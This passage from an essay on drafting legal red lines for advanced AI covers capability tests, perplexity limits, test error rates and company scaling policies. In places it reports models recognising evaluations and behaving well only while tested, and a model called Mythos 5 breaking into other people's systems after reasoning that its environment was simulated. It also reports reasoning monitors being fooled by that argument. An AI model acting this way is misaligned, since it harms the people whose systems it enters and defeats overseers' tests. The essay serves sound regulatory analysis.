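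In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The specialists widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, but they split over what role compute thresholds should play. The survey did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea in the first place.

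Developer size is an even simpler test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which an auditor can verify. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it makes little sense for a red line, because a pathogen is just as dangerous when a start-up's model helped to design it. A large company could also avoid a size test by putting a risky product into a small subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue.

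### Capability tests and estimated risk

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how these tests usually work for biological weapons. Testers give novices a simulated version of some core steps in making a weapon, let half of them use the model, and measure how much it raises their success rate.

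The wording of a prohibition must specify whether safeguards count. Schuett and colleagues included safeguards in their survey's definition of a capability threshold but not in its definition of a red line. If a statute uses only the phrase "dangerous capability", a company can argue that its filters are good enough.

A harder problem is that the tests may not be good enough for a law to rely on. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. When a model fails at a task in a test, that shows only that these testers didn't get it to succeed with the time and tools they had, and someone with better tools may succeed a month later.

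One answer is to set the legal line below the level that would do real harm. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins of safety. It cites Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that revisions within months might reach the critical level. An early warning gives a regulator time to act, but the paper objects that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it and decided what to do next.

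Estimated risk goes further by measuring how much harm to expect. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some catastrophic attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a new model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If each successful attack kills 10,000 people, expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 1,000.

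The calculation shows how much safeguards reduce the risk. If filters stop 90 of the 100 people from getting any help, expected attacks are 90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.019 a year. That is about a fifth of the 0.1 expected without filters, but almost double the 0.01 expected without the model. A legal limit of 0.05 would allow the model with filters and ban it without them.

But nobody knows the inputs. The number of people who attempt such attacks could be 10 or 1,000, and access to the model might lead others to try, so the answer could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Trials also can't measure success rates this low. To have a 95% chance of seeing one success at a rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 participants to attempt the whole attack, which would be impractical and unethical. Instead, they measure easier intermediate steps and extrapolate. The specialists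 in the survey listed the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk among the main obstacles to setting thresholds, and noted that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them. Estimated risk should guide where a line goes, but a line worded in terms of estimated risk would make every case a dispute between experts.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing models across companies by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

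The measure works like this. Take a passage of *N* tokens that the model has not seen. At each position, note the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model by rewarding good answers and successful actions.

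*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI also published its own perplexity scores for the first time, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (these are log-perplexities, since perplexity itself cannot go below 1). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

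On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a company proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It says that limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal supplies one part of a prohibition, a measure of what is being limited, but as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

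Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

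Loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than another reasoning model, o3, but scores only 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little OpenAI's own loss figures changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If a government had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, it would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

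Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could escape the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The company's earlier assessment of the break-ins, however, found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and found that adding training environments designed for alignment reduced it.

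Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12, but one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 15. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model looks far closer to the limit. A regulator could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same secret text. The choice of text would still matter, because a model trained mostly on computer code will do better on code.

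Still, perplexity has advantages over compute. A more efficient method lowers a model's loss, so perplexity reflects improvements that a compute threshold would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to build limits around. It can also be measured before reinforcement learning and well before release. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Kaplan similarly lists capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research.

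Perplexity therefore looks more useful as a trigger for testing than as a red line. A government could require developers to notify it and submit to capability tests when a model's perplexity falls below a certain level, and base the prohibition on the results. Developers would then gain less by gaming perplexity, provided that compute or some other measure could also trigger the tests.

### When the test is wrong

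All of these schemes end with a test, and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it catches 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and flags 4.75 of the 95 safe ones, so about half of the models that the regulator blocks are safe.

Even a fairly good test can block about as many safe models as dangerous ones, because safe models are so much more common. Blocking may still be worthwhile. If releasing a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much damage as withholding a safe one, a ban that is wrong half the time still prevents far more harm than it causes. But a company whose model has been blocked can truthfully tell a court that there is about an even chance it did nothing wrong.

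Testing the flagged models a second time would block far fewer safe models if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. The second test would confirm 4.05 of the dangerous models and only 0.24 of the safe ones, so about 6% of the models blocked would be safe. But 19% of dangerous models would now get through, up from 10%. If both tests share a flaw, such as the same unrealistic scenario, the second test would help much less than calculated here.

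Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A regulator who drew 1,000 runs at random from the same collection would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, that limit is about one run in 33.

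Testers can do much better by recreating the circumstances that lead to harmful behavior. When Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included such an exercise. Regulators' tests will have similar gaps, and regulators will discover some of them only after an accident.

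The arithmetic so far assumes that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. But models increasingly recognise tests, and Pachocki expects this awareness to grow along with capability. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches 2.25 dangerous models instead of 4.5 and still flags 4.75 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models are safe. More seriously, the share of dangerous models among those that pass rises from about 0.6% to 3%.

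Awareness that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, or they might have called it a simulation and carried on, as Mythos 5 did. The test result is consistent with either possibility, so a regulator who blocked the models because of it could be making a good decision or a bad one.

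Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic used its incident records to test new automated monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that watched and blocked actions as they happened caught such behaviour reliably. This favours evidence of what a system did over evidence of what it wrote. The second draft therefore makes actual entry into somebody's computer a breach on its own, so the developer would be liable even if its model had passed every test.

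## How much to fix in advance and how much to leave open

A ban on entering other people's computers without permission can stay the same for decades, but regulators have to update the tests they use to enforce it because models and testing methods change within months. Legislators therefore have to decide which parts of a prohibition to fix in the statute and which to leave for someone to settle later.

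### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards. Legislators set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, when applying it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the work each requires. Rules take more work to write, because legislators have to decide in advance what to require. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone who wants to obey has to guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to work it out for itself. When similar cases come up often, the extra work of writing a rule is worthwhile because it is done only once.

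Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*, so the rule is cheaper over more than 20 cases.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. People who complain that rules are rigid often mean that a particular rule is crude and treats different cases alike. Adding detail to the rule can sometimes fix that without leaving anything open.

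Catastrophic harm from AI is hard to place in this scheme. It is rare, which favours a standard, because legislators could spend years specifying a disaster that never happens or that happens in some other way. But it can't be repaired afterwards, which favours a rule. If a court decides what safeguards would have been "reasonable" only after an engineered pandemic, its decision comes too late for the people who died. Damages also deter less than they should. A firm worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has reason to plan as if the harm were a tenth of its real size.

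The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Kaplow's comparison depends on how often people have to apply the law, and a firm applies a deployment ban each time it plans a release. If ten developers each release three major models a year, they would apply the ban 30 times a year, even if no catastrophe ever occurs. A rule therefore makes sense for acts that recur in much the same form, such as publishing a model's parameters. It makes less sense for dangers that nobody has described yet. For those, an authority could apply a standard before each release, which would give the firm an answer in time but delay the product.

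A rule fixed in advance can also turn out to be wrong. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading reasoning system. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill. Earlier drafts had let a regulator define which models were covered, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. The start-ups' concern was reasonable, since a definition that an agency can change is harder to plan around.

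### What vagueness does to compliance

Suppose a firm pays 1 for each unit of safeguards, and a regulator always fines it if its safeguards fall below the line. If the line is at 60 units and the fine is 70, the firm buys 60 units because they cost less than the fine.

Now suppose the firm knows only that the line is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 80. If it buys *x* units in that range, its chance of a fine is (80 − *x*)/40, so its expected cost is

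*x* + 70 × (80 − *x*)/40

With 60 units of safeguards, the firm's total cost is 95. With 80 units, it is sure to avoid the fine but spends 80. Buying no safeguards and paying the fine costs 70, which is the cheapest option, so a firm that would have obeyed a clear line buys no safeguards when the line is vague.

If the fine rises to 100, the result reverses. Buying nothing costs the firm 100, buying 60 units costs 110 on average, and buying 80 costs 80. The firm therefore buys 80 units, 20 more than the clear line required.

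*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference for this result, and the mathematics is in an earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). Craswell and Calfee identify two opposing effects. A firm that might escape liability has less reason to be careful. But extra care also lowers the chance of having to pay at all, which gives the firm a reason to do more than the law requires. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty and on how the firm's uncertainty is spread.

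In this example no flat fine gets the firm to buy exactly 60 units. The firm pays a fine below 80 and buys 80 units to avoid a larger one. A fine that grows with the shortfall works better. At 2 per missing unit, the firm's expected cost is lowest when it buys 60. Calfee and Craswell's formula gives this rate by dividing the harm from a marginal breach by the probability of punishment, which here is one half. But the regulator has to know where the firm thinks the line might be, and somebody has to be able to measure the size of a breach.

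The effect of a vague line also depends on what a firm's safeguards cost. Suppose a second firm pays 1.5 per unit. It will obey a clear line at 60, because complying costs 90 and the fine is 100. Under the vague line, it would have to spend 120 to be sure of avoiding the fine, so it buys no safeguards. The same vague law can therefore lead the first firm to overspend and the second to ignore it, and the second may well be the firm whose product is harder to make safe.

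*Probabilistic Compliance* also finds that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant behaviour. Greater certainty tends to benefit firms too, which gives a regulator something to bargain with. In Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, large, well-advised companies are willing to accept less favourable rules if they are clear. The first firm, for example, spends 80 when it faces the vague line and a fine of 100, so it would prefer any clear line below 80, including one at 75.

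### Ambiguity as a strategy

Governments sometimes leave a line vague on purpose. If every firm knows that the required safety level is 60 on some scale, every firm will aim for 60, and if 70 is needed to avoid the danger, they will all fall short. Knowing exactly where the line is also helps firms work around it.

Diplomats have the same problem. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for one form of it, in which an opponent takes a series of small steps, each too minor to justify the threatened response. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) examines the Berlin blockade, in which the Soviet Union and the Western powers looked for ways to gain ground without crossing the other side's line on the use of force. An opponent who doesn't know where the line is may stay further away from it.

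An adversary facing a vague red line may also guess wrong and cross it, or decide that it won't be enforced. In August 2012 President Obama said that the US red line in Syria was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus". He didn't say how many weapons would cross the line or how the United States would respond. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria's government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and it promised the opposition more support. On 21 August a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed far more people (1,429 by the US government's count, though other estimates were much lower).

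Obama prepared a military strike, then asked Congress to authorise it, but neither chamber held a floor vote. In September 2013 the US and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 an international mission had shipped out the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. In April 2017 Syrian government forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun.

Critics say the episode proves that an unenforced red line destroys a government's credibility. Defenders of the policy reply that the threat led to the removal of more chemical weapons than bombing would have. Both have a point, since the threat failed to deter the attack but then helped force a partial disarmament. The vagueness about how much chemical weapons use would cross the line probably mattered in the first year, when small attacks drew only a mild response. It no longer mattered after Ghouta, because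 Syria had clearly crossed the line. The problem then was that the US had not settled what it would do or who had to approve it.

Schelling thought an uncertain response could still deter, because an opponent may not want to run the risk. This works better in a nuclear crisis than in regulation, where companies will challenge penalties in court by arguing that they had no fair notice. A regulator can also get most of the benefits of ambiguity in safer ways. If it wants 80 units of safeguards, it can set a clear line at 80 and a fine higher than the cost of meeting it. If it worries that developers will train their models to pass, it can publish the line and keep the test questions secret. Neither method stops a firm from exploiting a gap in the definition, so a clause against deliberate evasion is probably worth some vagueness.

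### What happened to the promises to pause

Since 2023, AI companies have set their own red lines and kept the right to change them. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 provide for updates, and the three leading American developers have each revised theirs in ways that affect their promises to stop.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments that required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety work fell behind. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, planning to fill them in once it knew more.

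Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might find the higher safeguards impossible to achieve alone. For the last point, it cited a RAND report that describes the strongest level of security for model parameters as "currently not possible".

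The first reason is the most troubling for anyone drafting a law. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The threshold for automating AI research raised a similar problem. In the 10 February entry of its log of revisions (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

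A government that adopted the same thresholds would have the same difficulty. The other two reasons, however, are arguments for a government line. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says Anthropic "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to its own industry-wide recommendations, but will try to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also says the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

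The company is no longer required to pause, but it made clear in April that it still can. It also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These changes did not satisfy people who had taken the old policy as a promise. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless.

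OpenAI still commits to halting development in some cases, but it has changed the terms. Its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the halt depends on a model's capabilities and lasts only until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible, but objected that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

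The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes this to competitive pressure and reports that OpenAI promised to make any such change cautiously. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but told his followers that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

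The framework had its first serious trial in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company decided on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI had also just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra under new security rules, but a significant number of other tasks were on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

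OpenAI did better than critics of voluntary frameworks might have predicted. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays", including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. But its framework called for a halt, and OpenAI halted only partially. Whether the partial halt kept the company's promise depends on when it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI had the power to check. The company also announced it would revise the framework.

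In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. In the February 2025 revision, the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some protections do society little good if only one developer uses them. METR still counted the next version among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development.

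So all three companies now make some of their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic told Business Insider that it changed its policy because of "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. If a statute bound every developer, companies could no longer justify loosening their limits by pointing to unregulated rivals.

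State laws that make companies follow their own published frameworks may not fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law currently requires. If a promise appears only in the voluntary framework, a company may be able to drop it without legal penalty.

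### Keeping a legal line up to date

Statutes are harder to revise than company policies, so drafters use several methods to make parts of a law easier to change. One is to put the prohibition in the statute and the technical details in an annex that a regulator can amend. For example, the statute might ban the release of any model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, while the annex lists the tests, the pass marks and the accepted safeguards.

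The drafter then has to guess which parts will age. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's AI Act lets officials amend its annexes and procedures but not its core definitions. Some of its duties apply to models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Amending an annex doesn't help with new subjects either, so the EU had to pass an amending regulation to ban nudification. Letting a regulator set the threshold for a prohibition also carries a political risk, because the regulator can make the prohibition ineffective without changing the statute. For example, it could decide that a model gives "serious" help only if it raises novices' success rate by 60 percentage points instead of 20. The legislature can guard against this by fixing the range within which the regulator may set the threshold.

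Scheduled reviews are easy to write into law but can easily be neglected. Anthropic's original policy called for new evaluations every three months. After completing one round three days late, the company lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. It may have done so, but AI can change a lot in six months. A review requirement also obliges an agency only to consider a change. It has more effect if the law sets a default, such as a threshold proposed by independent advisers that takes effect on a set date unless the agency acts.

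An expiry date forces the legislature to decide whether to renew a prohibition or let it end. This suits limits that rest on reasons that may be temporary, such as Anthropic's argument that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It works badly for permanent dangers. The US programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it in time, although the threat remained. Only 27 bills became law that year, by Winter and Bullock's count. An expiry date also means the affected companies know in advance when blocking one vote would end the prohibition.

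Under a rebuttable presumption, the law treats a model as dangerous once it crosses an easily measured threshold, unless the developer shows that it isn't. This helps correct the errors of crude measures such as training compute, but the burden of proof may decide every important case. Anthropic, for example, could show neither that its model's biological risk was low nor that it was high. On that evidence, a presumption of danger would have blocked the model, while a presumption of safety would have allowed its release. Somebody has to bear the uncertainty, so this isn't a reason to avoid presumptions, but legislators should choose deliberately who bears it. For irreversible harms it should be the developer, which has most of the evidence and can pay for more.

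A firm that is unsure whether a deployment would cross a red line could ask for an advance ruling, as taxpayers do before a planned transaction. This would remove much of the uncertainty in Craswell and Calfee's model without making the statute more detailed. But a ruling covers only the facts the firm described, and developers keep changing their models. If the regulator takes four months and the firm updates its model every two, each ruling will apply to an old version. Private rulings would also let large companies with good lawyers learn more than everyone else about where the line is. Publishing the rulings with dangerous details removed would help, as would making each one lapse when the model changes materially or new evidence of danger appears.

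The last device lets a regulator tighten a limit quickly but loosen it only slowly, after notice and public debate. It suits irreversible harms, because wrongly delaying a release does less harm than wrongly allowing one. It would also have slowed the changes of 2025 and 2026. If Anthropic had been required to give the public six months' notice before loosening its policy, its commitment to pause would have lasted until late August 2026, after the first reports of models breaking into other people's systems.

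Mistakes accumulate under such an arrangement, though. Suppose a regulator tightens the rules four times a year, half of those changes turn out to be unnecessary, and each takes two years to reverse. After the first two years, four unnecessary restrictions will be in force at any time. If every urgent change lapses after three months unless the regulator confirms it with published reasons, and the regulator lets the unnecessary ones lapse, the average number in force falls to one half. Officials acting quickly are also tempted to skip the explanation, as the US government did when it left its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models unpublished. Other companies can't learn where the line is from an order they can't read.

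These devices work best on different parts of a prohibition. For a ban on releasing models that help with biological weapons, it seems sensible to put the banned act, who is bound by the ban and the maximum penalty in the statute, with no expiry date. The tests can go in an annex that the regulator can tighten at once and loosen after six months' notice. A developer whose model fails a test can try to rebut the result before release.

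### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would leave more open than that. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it to some degree because of its military uses, and that the institutions for doing so take years to build. So they conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later.

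The proposal is "radical" because they want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. This includes confidential reporting to government, whistleblower protection, testing institutes, better security for model parameters, and hiring more experts than current duties require. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They argue that a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95% chance of wasting the money and a 5% chance of improving the transition.

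Their main evidence against acting early is that governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. By contrast, they think the hands-off approach to the early internet has held up well. They add that regulation is hard to reverse once agencies and firms have adapted to it.

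Winter and Bullock also answer several objections. Officials with more capacity might use it too eagerly, so elected bodies should oversee them. Flexible rules can weaken democratic control, but an unprepared government may improvise something less democratic in an emergency. A government might also turn its new powers on its enemies, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. Because of this risk, they do not propose expanding emergency powers. They also argue against relying on private governance, because a group of companies can't force a defector to comply.

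The plan is weakest on timing. Information and expert staff don't give a government legal authority to stop a release, and Winter and Bullock themselves say that Congress passes few laws. Even in California, they write, amending the cost figure in SB 1047 would have taken many months. If a testing institute finds a dangerous model three months before its release and a new law takes a year, the law will come too late to stop the release. Officials would then use whatever old emergency power they could find, which is the kind of improvisation Winter and Bullock want to avoid. A carefully limited power to block releases takes years to build, just as competent institutions do.

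Waiting also preserves options only while the harm is reversible. Once a developer publishes the parameters of a model that helps people make biological weapons, no later government can choose to keep them secret. A bad law is also hard to remove, as Winter and Bullock could reply, but a legislature can still repeal it after a few years of argument. Their reasoning about the 5% chance applies here too. If a narrow ban reduces innovation only slightly, a small chance that it prevents a catastrophe is enough to justify it.

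Their proposal leaves room for such a ban. They favour if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and a legislature could pass one now that applies to nothing yet on the market. Anthropic's experience suggests choosing a trigger that is easy to verify. As models approached the threshold of being "capable of significantly helping" with a weapon, it became harder to judge whether they had reached it. A failed test named in the statute, or a recorded break-in, would leave much less room for dispute.

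## The European Union's banned AI practices

The European Union has already had to decide what to fix in advance and what to leave open. Article 5 of the AI Act puts its bans in the statute, where only new legislation can change them, and leaves the detail to guidelines, regulators and courts. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways that are likely to cause significant harm
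- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same result
- score people on their behaviour or character, leading to bad treatment that is unrelated or out of proportion to what they did (social scoring)
- predict whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
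- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data, such as faces, to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

The bans on nudification and child sexual abuse material brought the number of prohibited practices to ten in 2026. Many of the ten bans have conditions or exceptions. A legal study of the original eight, *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), divides them into absolute and relative prohibitions and describes the restrictive scope of Article 5 as limited.

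The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to the original bans. It is about 135 pages long and came out two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

### Harmful manipulation

To enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things and a plausible causal link between them.

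The EU's bans apply only if someone has supplied or used the AI system. Giving free access counts as supply. Research and testing before release are exempt, so a laboratory can study subliminal messages that a company could not legally put in a harmful product.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice, messages tailored to a person's weaknesses, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings that rewarded them during training. The Commission would not apply the ban to incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

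The technique must then appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't have. A regulator need only show that this is likely. It would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can look at one individual if the system tailors its messages to each user.

Finally, the resulting behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. For example, suppose a company offers a chatbot that encourages healthy habits, but the chatbot pushes some users to exercise without resting or drinking water. If a heart attack is a reasonably likely result and the company has taken no suitable precautions, the Commission considers the chatbot banned, even though the company meant well.

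The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques also include a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well, and then returns to its old behaviour. This is close to the behaviour red lines that Russell and colleagues discuss, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Besides showing that the system recognised the test, a regulator would have to show that the deception changed somebody's decision, such as a tester's decision to approve a release, and that significant harm was likely to result.

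### What counts as significant harm

The AI Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The ban covers death and serious damage to health, as well as chatbots that encourage suicide or violent crime. The Commission also gives the example of a companion app that makes users so emotionally dependent that they may become suicidal. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally excluded, though they may count if the victims are children. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in the user's own life that the provider could not foresee. The ban may also exclude a chatbot that merely gets facts wrong, if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the chatbot is not deployed in a sensitive area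 such as health or elections.

Financial harm is less clear, because the Commission doesn't say how large a loss must be. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a million people into wasting €20 each. The total loss is €20 million, and the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant. But it also says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant, which a loss of €20 usually isn't. Two regulators could therefore apply the same guidelines to this chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

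The guidelines also say that a regulator judging whether harm was "reasonably likely" should consider whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it, although the text of the manipulation ban does not mention precautions. This is fair to careful firms, but it makes the ban resemble an ordinary duty of care. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, likewise tells firms in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

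The Commission wants regulators to interpret all the bans narrowly, partly because breaking them brings the highest fines. So a legislature that raises the penalty for crossing a red line may unintentionally reduce what the red line covers.

### Live face recognition by police

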